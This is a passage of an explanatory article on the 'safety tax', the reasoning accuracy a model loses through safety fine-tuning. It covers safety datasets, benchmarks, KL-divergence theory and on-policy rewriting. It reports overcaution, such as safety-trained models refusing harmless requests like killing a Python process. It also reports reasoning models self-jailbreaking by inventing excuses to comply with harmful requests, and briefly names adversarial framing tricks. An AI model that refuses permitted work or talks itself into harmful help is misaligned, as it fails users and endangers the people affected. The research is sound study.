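# Safety training data that does not match a model's own outputs, and whether on-policy rewriting preserves reasoning

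## What is the safety tax, and how is it measured?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, in January 2025. These models outperform ordinary language models in mathematics, science and programming. Many also comply with requests for help with fraud, violence or other crimes, so developers train them further on examples of safe behaviour, mostly refusals.

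The safety tax is the reasoning accuracy that a model loses through safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Safety Tax*, where they measured average losses of 7 and 31 percentage points when they trained the same model on two different sets of safety examples. Askell and colleagues had already discussed an "alignment tax" in 2021, the possibility that a model with safety training is weaker than one without it, according to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*.

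Most safety examples are external data, written by people or by a model other than the one being trained (the target model). One explanation for the safety tax is that these examples differ from what the target model would write for the same prompts, so learning to reproduce them disrupts its reasoning as well as changing its refusals. If this is right, a developer could lower the tax by having the target model write or rewrite the examples.

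### How a model learns from safety examples

A safety training example for a reasoning model consists of a prompt, a reasoning trace that considers the prompt, and a final answer. Usually the prompt is a harmful request and the answer is a refusal, though some datasets also include harmless prompts with helpful answers.

The usual way to train on such examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce fixed responses token by token. With $N$ examples, each made of a prompt $x_i$, a trace $y_i^{\text{cot}}$ and an answer $y_i^{\text{ans}}$, Xie and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

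$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_\theta\left(y_i^{\text{cot}},\, y_i^{\text{ans}} \mid x_i\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $f_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole response given the prompt. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum of penalties, one per token. A token with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training computes the loss on a small batch of examples, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, then repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The dataset supplies every word, and training makes those words more probable whether or not the model would have generated them.

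Developers also use SFT to create reasoning models by training an ordinary model on traces that a stronger reasoning model wrote, which is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on the open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (weights). Researchers call them R1-7B, R1-70B and so on. Two other models that recur in this research, s1.1 and LIMO, are Qwen models that went through SFT on only about a thousand reasoning examples each. The alternative to SFT is reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1 itself. The model writes its own attempts at problems, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

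### Why reasoning training weakens earlier safety training

Developers often build reasoning models from models that have already had safety training, and much of the effect of that training is lost during reasoning training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared reasoning models with the original models they were built from on 313 harmful prompts. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time, even though the added training covered only harmless subjects such as mathematics and code.

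The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the same prompts were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% unsafe. But their reasoning before answering had changed. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, an s1.1 model supposed in its trace that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this, and then supplied the plan. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for phrases typical of such excuses ("maybe the user", "hypothetical") and found none, so the model had not simply copied the habit. They also compared the internal activations of s1.1-7B with those of its Qwen base model, and found that the reasoning training had moved them strongly towards a pattern associated with compliance.

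*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar diagnosis by a different method. It reports that reasoning models could tell harmful from harmless requests about as well as ordinary instruction-tuned models. Adding an instruction before every prompt to determine whether the request was harmful before responding reduced the rate at which R1-7B complied with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%, with no training. The paper's explanation is that reasoning training emphasizes solving the task so heavily that the model fails to use its knowledge of what is harmful. If so, safety training has little to teach a reasoning model about harm and mainly has to get it to act on judgements it can already make. That would help explain why a thousand examples can be enough.

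### Four safety datasets

Much of the later research uses the same few safety datasets, which differ considerably in who wrote them and how.

DirectRefusal is the simplest dataset. Huang and colleagues took harmful questions and refusals from an existing collection, BeaverTails-refusal, and put the same short trace before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" The dataset has 1,000 examples and contains almost no reasoning.

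*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, used responses from R1-70B without instructing it how to reason about safety. The researchers drew 50,000 prompts in equal parts from four categories of a public dataset, WildJailbreak: plainly worded harmful requests, plainly worded harmless ones, and a disguised or adversarial version of each. R1-70B wrote five responses to every prompt. The researchers kept a prompt only if all five responses passed a check by the classifier Llama-Guard, then picked one of the five at random. The resulting dataset has 40,000 examples with long traces, and 55% of the prompts are harmless.

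In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote their training examples, how to reason. They started with 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted each prompt into one or more of eight categories, such as privacy or self-harm. The researchers had written a policy for each category, with an objective and a list of rules. DeepSeek-R1 received each prompt with the matching policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly discarding examples from the categories and sources that had the most.

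An invented example shows how STAR-1 differs from DirectRefusal. Suppose the prompt is "How can I read my flatmate's diary without her noticing?" In the style of DirectRefusal, the trace is the one fixed sentence, and the answer might be, "I can't help with reading someone's diary in secret, as that would invade her privacy. If you are worried about her, you could ask how she is." In the style of STAR-1, the trace might read, "Okay, so the user wants to read a flatmate's diary without her knowing. That brings in the privacy policy, since a diary is personal information and she hasn't agreed to share it. The first rule says to refuse when there is no consent. Nothing here points to an emergency. I should decline briefly, without a lecture, and maybe suggest talking to her." A short refusal follows. Real STAR-1 traces are longer, typically four to eight paragraphs by the count of Xie and colleagues,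 and they quote the policy.

R1-ACT is based on the diagnosis that reasoning models have knowledge of what is harmful but fail to use it. To address this, In and colleagues gave every trace the same three steps: understanding the problem, assessing its harmfulness, and reasoning towards a solution. For harmful prompts, which they sampled from SafeChain, they kept the opening sentence written by R1-70B, added a sentence from GPT-4o beginning "I think this instruction is", and ended with a fixed statement that no further consideration is necessary. They left out the answer after these traces, which saved computation and did not reduce safety or reasoning in pilot runs. For harmless prompts, R1-70B went on to write a plan and a full answer. The paper reports 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples, while Xie and colleagues count 859 and 100.

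| Dataset | Examples | Writer of the trace | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | One fixed sentence | Not reported |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | R1-70B | 1,052 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1, guided by a written policy | 359 |
| R1-ACT | About 1,000 | R1-70B, GPT-4o and a fixed closing sentence | 171 |

The token counts come from In and colleagues. For a target model such as s1.1, all four datasets are external data. This is less clear for one of DeepSeek's distilled models, because R1 or a related model wrote most of SafeChain and STAR-1.

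### What the benchmarks count

Researchers measure the tax by running the same reasoning tests before and after safety training and comparing the scores. Four tests are common. The usual GSM8K test set has 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems. MATH-500 has 500 harder mathematics problems. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and its most used subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. AIME is a competition for strong American school students, and the 2024 edition has 30 problems.

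Those sizes affect how far a reader can trust a difference in scores. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Three teams tested R1-7B on AIME before and after training on the full SafeChain dataset. Jiang and colleagues found that the score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, In and colleagues found that it fell from 43.3% to 16.7%, and Wang and colleagues found that it rose from 46.7% to 50.0%. The model, dataset and test were nominally the same, but the measured tax ranged from a loss of eight problems to a gain of one. Different settings may explain part of the spread. For instance, In and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a trace that runs past the limit never reaches its answer. Averages over several benchmarks are more reliable than any single AIME score.

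To measure safety, researchers give the model harmful requests and have another model judge the replies. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests that plainly violate usage policies (some papers use 310). HarmBench includes harmful requests written by humans and a judge model trained to recognise harmful replies. WildJailbreak is harder. Language models wrote its adversarial prompts using tricks from real conversations between people and chatbots, such as presenting the request as part of a crime novel. Most papers test on a sample of 250. BeaverTails includes harmful questions and its own moderation model, and the harmful score is the percentage of questions that get a harmful answer. Papers report some results as the share of harmful or compliant replies, where lower is better, and others as the share of safe replies, where higher is better.

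Automatic safety judges make mistakes, and their verdicts can depend on which part of a reply they evaluate. Jiang and colleagues had people label 272 replies from six reasoning models as safe or unsafe and compared several automatic judges with those labels. Llama-Guard matched the human labels in 88.2% of cases, and a simple search for refusal phrases matched them in 70.2%. The same team also judged traces and answers from the R1 models separately on StrongREJECT. In 22.4% of the responses, an unsafe trace came with a safe answer, so a judge that evaluates only answers would pass them.

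A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on all of these safety tests, so XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using prompts that only sound dangerous. After training on STAR-1, R1-7B refused to say where to buy something to weed a garden, apparently because of the word "weed". After training on R1-ACT, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine operation in programming. R1-ACT includes a hundred harmless examples to limit such errors. With these examples, In and colleagues found that R1-7B complied with 69.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 22.4% without them. Its compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 4.1% to 17.1%.

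### The experiment that named the tax

Huang and colleagues tested a claim from the SafeChain paper that safety training can make a reasoning model safer without harming its reasoning. They used a simplified, two-stage version of the process DeepSeek describes for making R1, in which an ordinary model receives reasoning training and then safety training. For the first stage, they downloaded models that already had reasoning training, with s1.1-32B as the main one. For the second, they ran SFT on all the model's weights for five epochs, using 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. The SafeChain sample contained only plainly worded harmful prompts. The second stage took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors.

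The reasoning benchmarks were AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500. Harmfulness was measured on 1,000 BeaverTails questions that were not in the model's training data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
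| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training raised average accuracy by 22.6 points and nearly quadrupled the harmful score. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model below the ordinary Qwen model on all three tests. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful score, so the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

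Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference in kind with a request for "the f word" in Spanish. The original s1.1-32B reasoned for several hundred words and found a Spanish swear word beginning with f. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer, but it listed other swear words and wrongly concluded that Spanish has no direct equivalent starting with f. After DirectRefusal training, it produced the fixed sentence and a polite refusal. The experiment did not include XSTest or a similar measure, so we can't tell from the harmful score of 0.80 how many harmless questions the DirectRefusal model would also refuse.

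Results were broadly similar for two other reasoning models of the same size, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model (DeepSeek-32B below) and LIMO-32B. The paper reports only GPQA results for these two.

| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA before safety training | 58.59 | 55.56 | 49.49 |
| GPQA after DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 40.40 | 34.85 |
| GPQA after SafeChain | 51.52 | 54.55 | 41.41 |
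| Harmful score before safety training | 60.40 | 50.70 | 29.50 |
| Harmful score after DirectRefusal | 0.80 | 6.30 | 1.20 |
| Harmful score after SafeChain | 30.80 | 42.10 | 30.50 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety when a model is trained for one after the other. The LIMO results don't fit that conclusion well, because training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's GPQA score by 8 points while its harmful score rose by one point. Since the model did not become safer, a gain in safety can't explain the lost accuracy, and it makes sense to look for the cause in the training data and procedure. The experiment also covers only SFT, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether safety training by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1, would reduce reasoning in the same way.

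SafeChain conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results less than it first appears to, because the two papers used different training setups and models. Jiang and colleagues, who wrote SafeChain, trained R1-7B and R1-8B for two epochs on all 40,000 examples, more than half of them harmless. On MATH-500, R1-7B went from 83.4% to 83.6%, and R1-8B from 86.6% to 83.2%. Huang and colleagues used only harmful prompts, more epochs, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times as high, and, for their main result, a model from outside the DeepSeek family. STAR-1 and R1-ACT also tested DeepSeek's distilled models with the lower learning rate and found small taxes. STAR-1 reports an average loss of 1.1% over five models, and R1-ACT reports a loss of 3.1 points for R1-7B. Xie and colleagues later trained s1.1-7B on both datasets with the higher rate and measured far larger losses.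 The small taxes therefore occurred with DeepSeek models trained on largely DeepSeek-written text, but also with gentler training, and comparing across papers cannot separate the two effects.

The DeepSeek-32B column allows a cleaner comparison because the training settings stay the same and only the target model changes. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's GPQA score by 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B and 8 for LIMO-32B. Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain's traces came from R1-70B, a model closely related to DeepSeek-32B, and conjecture that "in-distributional" safety data, meaning data that resembles what the target model would produce, might do less damage. DirectRefusal, which no DeepSeek model wrote, lowered DeepSeek-32B's score by 15 points, about as much as LIMO-32B's, so DeepSeek-32B is not simply more resistant to safety training.

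Still, the evidence is thin. The one-point loss is two questions out of 198, and a single GPQA score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so much of the gap between a loss of 1 point and a loss of 7 could be chance. Huang and colleagues also qualify the conjecture by noting that SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's harmful score by only 8.6 points, from 50.7 to 42.1, while s1.1-32B's fell by almost 30. Text close to what a model already writes may spare its reasoning simply because it changes the model very little, including its safety.

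## Why might safety data from another source harm a model's reasoning?

Huang and colleagues only conjectured that safety data close to a model's own writing does less damage to its reasoning, and Xie and colleagues made that idea their main hypothesis.

It can be shown mathematically that SFT moves a model's output probabilities towards those of the source that wrote the examples. When the examples contain text that the model was very unlikely to produce, training has to change the model more. This follows mathematically for the model's output scores, but for its weights the evidence is experimental. The conjecture is that these larger changes harm the model's reasoning because they fall on weights it also uses for mathematics and science.

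### What SFT aims at

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the probability that the source of the examples writes the response $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the target model writes it. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_y r(y)\,\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

This is the average, over the source's responses, of how much more probable each response is under the source than under the model, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It becomes very large when the source often writes something that the model gives almost no probability. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The order of the distributions matters because $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ usually differ.

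The SFT loss is the average of $-\log p(y)$ over responses from the source, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\left[-\log p(y)\right] = H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$$

$H(r)$ is the entropy of the source, which measures how varied its responses are. The dataset is fixed, so training cannot change $H(r)$ and can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the source exactly, including its decision to refuse, its phrasing, its response length and the order in which it considers things. A developer may want only the refusal, but the loss does not separate it from the rest.

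### How training responds to unlikely tokens

To choose a token, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct token (the one in the training example) has logit $z_c$ and probability $p$, the loss for that position is

$$-\log p = -z_c + \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

A logit's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit changes. For the correct token's logit, the gradient is $p - 1$, where $p is the probability the model gives that token, so its size is $1 - p$. Any other token's logit has a gradient equal to that token's probability. Training moves against the gradient, which raises the correct token's logit and lowers the others.

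Suppose a reasoning model begins its trace with "Okay" 90% of the time and with "I" 1% of the time. A training example that begins with "Okay" gives a gradient of size 0.1 on the correct token's logit. One that begins with "I", as every DirectRefusal trace does, gives a gradient of 0.99, almost ten times as large. Making "I" the usual first token also requires a larger change in its log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else). Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 increases its log-odds by 6.8, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases them by only 0.75.

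Whether an unlikely token does harm depends on how often it appears in the training data compared with how often the model would have produced it. A model's own writing contains unlikely tokens too. In a hundred openings sampled from this model, "I" appears about once, and that example pushes its logit up by 0.99 units. The other 99 openings each push it down by 0.01, which cancels the increase. Training on a model's own unfiltered responses therefore changes nothing on average, though small batches and repeated passes add some random movement. In DirectRefusal, however, all 1,000 examples push the logit for "I" up.

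The step from logits to weights is less certain because a weight affects many logits at once, and its gradient depends on everything between it and the output. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives limits on the gradient at each layer and reports that the size of the gradient over all weights was roughly proportional to $1-p$ in practice, so low-probability tokens dominated the updates. These measurements come from reinforcement learning, but a similar relation is likely in SFT because the reinforcement learning loss is a weighted version of the SFT loss.

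However, a larger gradient does not necessarily change the weights more. Xie and colleagues, like most people who train language models, used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's adjustment by the recent typical size of its gradient. This removes much of the difference in scale between datasets. Unlikely tokens still strongly influence the direction in which the weights move, and the model still must change more to fit them.

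Low-probability tokens also contain much of what a model has yet to learn. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes a trade-off between learning these tokens and preserving earlier abilities, and proposes giving the most weight to tokens of medium probability. Safety training cannot avoid this trade-off completely, because refusals are unlikely text for a model that complies with nearly every harmful request.

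### How much of the mismatch is unavoidable?

The mismatch between a dataset and a model can be divided into a part that any safe dataset would have and a part that depends on who wrote it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, which presents a method for having the target model write its own safety data, prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

Here $r$ is any source whose responses all pass a given safety filter, and $\alpha$ is the share of the target model's own responses that pass it. The distribution $p^{+}$ is the model's distribution $p$ restricted to responses that pass and rescaled to sum to one. For the proof, $p = \alpha\,p^{+}$ among responses that pass, and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives $-\log\alpha$ as a separate term.

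The first term comes from restricting the model to safe responses, so it is the same for every source. The second is the additional amount due to the source, which is zero only if the source produces safe responses in the same relative proportions as the target model.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.7, refuses with a short apology (style A) with probability 0.2, and refuses with a paragraph that cites a policy (style B) with probability 0.1. A teacher, another model that supplies the training examples, always refuses and uses style B much more often than style A.

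| Response | Target model | Target model's refusals only | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses, style A | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.1 |
| Refuses, style B | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.9 |

The filter accepts 30% of the target model's responses, so the unavoidable cost is $-\log 0.3 = 1.204$ nats. The teacher's excess is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.667} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.333} = 0.704 \text{ nats}$$

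The total is 1.908 nats. Replacing the teacher's examples with the model's own refusals would remove the 0.704 and leave the 1.204.

In this example the unavoidable part of the mismatch is larger than the excess, but long reasoning traces can reverse that. The unavoidable part depends only on how often the model already responds safely, and would be 13.8 nats even if the model did so once in a million attempts. The excess grows with each token. STAR-1 examples average 359 tokens, so if the teacher's phrasing added 0.05 nats per token, the excess would reach about 18 nats. The claim that phrasing makes up most of the mismatch is therefore plausible for long traces, though the 0.05 figure is only illustrative.

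Research on other tasks has found the same minimum. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studies why reinforcement learning erases less of a model's earlier knowledge than SFT does. It proves that sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers gives the distribution closest to the model's own, in KL divergence, among those that contain only right answers.

These results concern the text a developer trains on, and what training does to the model is a further question. Lee and colleagues point out that the divergence of the training data does not by itself determine how well the model performs afterwards. They give a bound for imperfect training on harmless prompts. If $\delta$ is the KL divergence between the filtered responses and the trained model, then any average score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, changes by at most

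$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

Even if the filter accepts every harmless response ($\alpha = 1$), the bound guarantees a change of at most 5 percentage points only when $\delta$ is at most 0.005 nats. This limit applies to the whole response, which may include a reasoning trace thousands of tokens long. The bound also gives no reason to expect $\delta$ to be small on mathematics problems if the training data contains none.

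### Why perplexity can mislead

Researchers rarely know a source's full distribution, so they often use perplexity to estimate the mismatch. They run the examples through the target model before fine-tuning it, average $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token, and raise $e$ to that average. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The minimum is 1, for text the model predicts with certainty. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), reference answers had an average perplexity of 4.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the perplexity of tokens in that model's own answers rarely exceeded 2.

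An average can hide the tokens that contribute most to the gradient. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of nine tokens and 0.01 to a tenth, the perplexity over all ten is only 1.74. Yet the unlikely token contributes a gradient of 0.99, more than the other nine combined.

Perplexity also falls when text is repetitive. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that adding meaningless repetitions to a passage lowered its perplexity, and that more repetition lowered it further. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows why with a toy model that has two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Its typical output switches tokens about once every ten tokens and has a perplexity of about 1.38. A string that never switches has a perplexity of 1.11, so it appears to match the model better than the model's typical output does.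 But the model would produce a hundred tokens without a switch in only about one of every 38,000 samples.

The cause is the entropy term in the SFT loss. Perplexity reflects the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so a source can lower it by being less varied, with no improvement in the match. Suppose a second teacher in the earlier example refuses every time in style A. If each response is treated as a single token, the figures are:

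| Source of refusals | KL divergence | Entropy | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's own | 1.204 | 0.637 | 1.840 | 6.3 |
| Teacher that prefers style B | 1.908 | 0.325 | 2.233 | 9.3 |
| Teacher that always uses style A | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 5.0 |

The teacher that always uses style A has the lowest perplexity, although its KL divergence is higher than that of the model's own refusals. Safety data often follows a template, so a low perplexity could mean that a dataset resembles the target model's writing or just that it is formulaic.

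One precaution is to compare a dataset with the model's normal range instead of looking for the lowest value, because a dataset far below the range would be as atypical as one far above it. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, estimates that range from 16 responses by the untrained model.

### Data mismatch and output drift

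The quantities above measure data mismatch by comparing training examples with the model before it is trained on them. Output drift is the difference between what the model writes before and after training. Papers use phrases such as "distribution shift" and "distributional gap" for both, which makes their evidence easy to misread.

| Paper | What the researchers compared | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
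| Lee and colleagues | Safety examples with the untrained model's predictions | Data mismatch |
| Xie and colleagues | Answers to MATH-500 before and after safety training | Output drift on reasoning problems |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Output probabilities before and after training, on prompts from the new task | Output drift on the training task |

The argument for rewriting safety data is that mismatch causes drift and drift goes with lost reasoning. But drift also depends on how much the model is trained. Training on very foreign text for a few small steps causes little drift despite the large mismatch. A model trained on its own refusals for many epochs may still drift a long way, even though the mismatch starts out small.

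Xie and colleagues' hypothesis is about mismatch, but they measure drift. They compared the answers in four ways, two based on shared wording and two on similarity of meaning. Drift on MATH-500 answers is nearly the same thing as the outcome, because a model that now fails problems it used to solve must have written different answers. A correlation between this drift and lower reasoning scores is therefore expected under almost any explanation of the safety tax. The correlation supports the mismatch hypothesis only if the size of the mismatch predicts the drift.

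### From changed weights to lost reasoning

The usual explanation for why copying a teacher's refusals would affect a model's mathematics answers is that both behaviours depend on the same weights. An explanation is needed because safety examples and mathematics problems are different prompts, so a model could in principle learn to copy the refusals exactly without changing any of its mathematics answers.

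Some evidence supports the idea that safety and usefulness share parts of a model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in a model's weights or activations that were specific to safety, which a developer could adjust separately, and found none. The directions with a strong effect on harmful behaviour also had a strong effect on usefulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions.

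*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines how fine-tuning a model on something other than safety can make it less safe, which is the reverse of the safety tax. It measures the overlap between the weight changes from fine-tuning and the directions in which weight changes most affect safe behaviour. More overlap predicted a greater loss of safety, even for datasets with no visible connection to harmful content. Measuring the overlap between the weight changes from safety training and the directions most important for mathematics would test the conjecture more directly.

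Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that full safety training alters the weights along many independent directions in every part of the network. They suggest that much of this change is unnecessary for safety and disturbs reasoning. When they confined training to a few directions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, a direct-refusal dataset made models about as safe as full training did, with little loss of reasoning. This supports the view that weight changes cause the harm, but it also shows that external data does not always harm reasoning much.

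There is evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture, that reasoning suffers in proportion to how far the weights move. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several measures of weight change in a small image-recognition network and found that they predicted forgetting poorly, since some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did. Output drift was a much better predictor. The researchers say they can't explain the mechanism, but mention interference between internal representations and limited capacity as possibilities.

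### What theory proves about data similarity

Xie and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025). Chen, Shen and colleagues prove that it helps for substitute safety data to be similar to the original safety data, which is different from being similar to the model's own outputs. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a new capability. The developer no longer has the original safety data, so adds a substitute to the training mix. Training minimises the loss on the capability data plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the substitute safety data, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of safety.

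Their first theorem gives an upper bound on the loss of safety, defined as how far the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible value. The bound is a sum of terms that shrink as $\lambda$ grows and as the substitute's prompts and responses become more like the original ones. "Data similarity" therefore means similarity between two safety datasets, and its benefit is better safety. The theorem does not compare safety data with the target model's own outputs or cover reasoning.

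Their second theorem does limit the loss of capability:

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{shared prompts}} \hat{D}(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\right)$$

$G_f$ is the excess loss on the capability data, $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, and $\hat{\mu}(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the responses to $x$ in the safety data and the capability data. Only prompts in both datasets count toward the limit. Harmful requests and mathematics problems have practically no prompts in common, so the limit would be zero and there would be no safety tax.

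Chen and colleagues get this result by assuming that log-probabilities are bounded, that the model can represent the response distributions exactly, and that training finds the best solution. Their proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that answers capability prompts as the capability data does and all other prompts as the safety data does. If training can produce this ideal model, learning to refuse does not harm its responses to other prompts, so the assumptions rule out interference through shared weights. The theorem also requires capability data in the training mix, while Huang and colleagues used only safety data in their second stage.

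Chen and colleagues come closer to testing whether it matters who wrote the data. They first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers by GPT-4. Orca stood in for safety data, although it is not a collection of refusals. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks, with one of two versions of the Alpaca dataset as the substitute. The two versions have the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and an older OpenAI model wrote them in the other. The GPT-4 version preserved the original training better at every value of $\lambda$ above zero. This is a clean comparison of two writers, but it measured loss on GPT-4's text rather than refusals or reasoning accuracy.

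Another of their theorems concerns a developer who uses no safety data and instead keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of their starting values. If the loss on the safety data changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in that region, safety gets worse by at most $L\epsilon$. The proof uses nothing specific to safety, so it also applies to reasoning data, where it formalizes the idea that small weight changes protect reasoning. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it cannot show that a large change does harm.

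How far the model moves depends on how the developer trains it as well as on the data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the safety lost in fine-tuning to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. They reduced unsafe responses by choosing these settings better, and they dispute the common belief that fine-tuning inevitably makes models less safe. Poor settings may also explain much of the loss in reasoning.

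## How is existing safety data rewritten in the target model's own words?

If the wording of safety examples causes part of the safety tax, a developer can reword the examples without changing what they teach. In on-policy rewriting, the target model restates external examples in its own words and then trains on the restatements. An early version of the method was meant to stop models from losing skills during ordinary fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues later applied it to safety data for reasoning models, and their models kept more of their reasoning ability after training on the rewritten data than on the originals. But rewriting removed only part of the tax, and it is uncertain how closely the rewrites resemble what the model would write unprompted.

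### Rewriting to prevent forgetting

Fine-tuning a chat model on one task often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attributed this mainly to the gap between a task's reference answers and what the model would write. In their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, the model receives each instruction with its reference answer and writes its own response, using the reference as a guide. This rewrite replaces the original text only if it passes a simple check. In mathematics, for example, a program checks that the rewrite's final answer matches the reference. The model then goes through SFT on the resulting data, with only the instruction as its prompt.

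Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, and used LoRA for all training. The table shows percentage accuracy on tests of tool use (OpenFunctions), arithmetic (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| Training data | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool use, original answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Tool use, rewritten answers | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
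| Programming, original answers | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Programming, rewritten answers | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting the tool-use data preserved almost all of the model's arithmetic ability and did not slow its learning of the new task, but most of the forgetting remained when the programming data was rewritten. The HumanEval scores are less informative than the others because the test has only 164 problems, so the lowest and highest scores, 9.8% and 15.2%, differ by nine problems.

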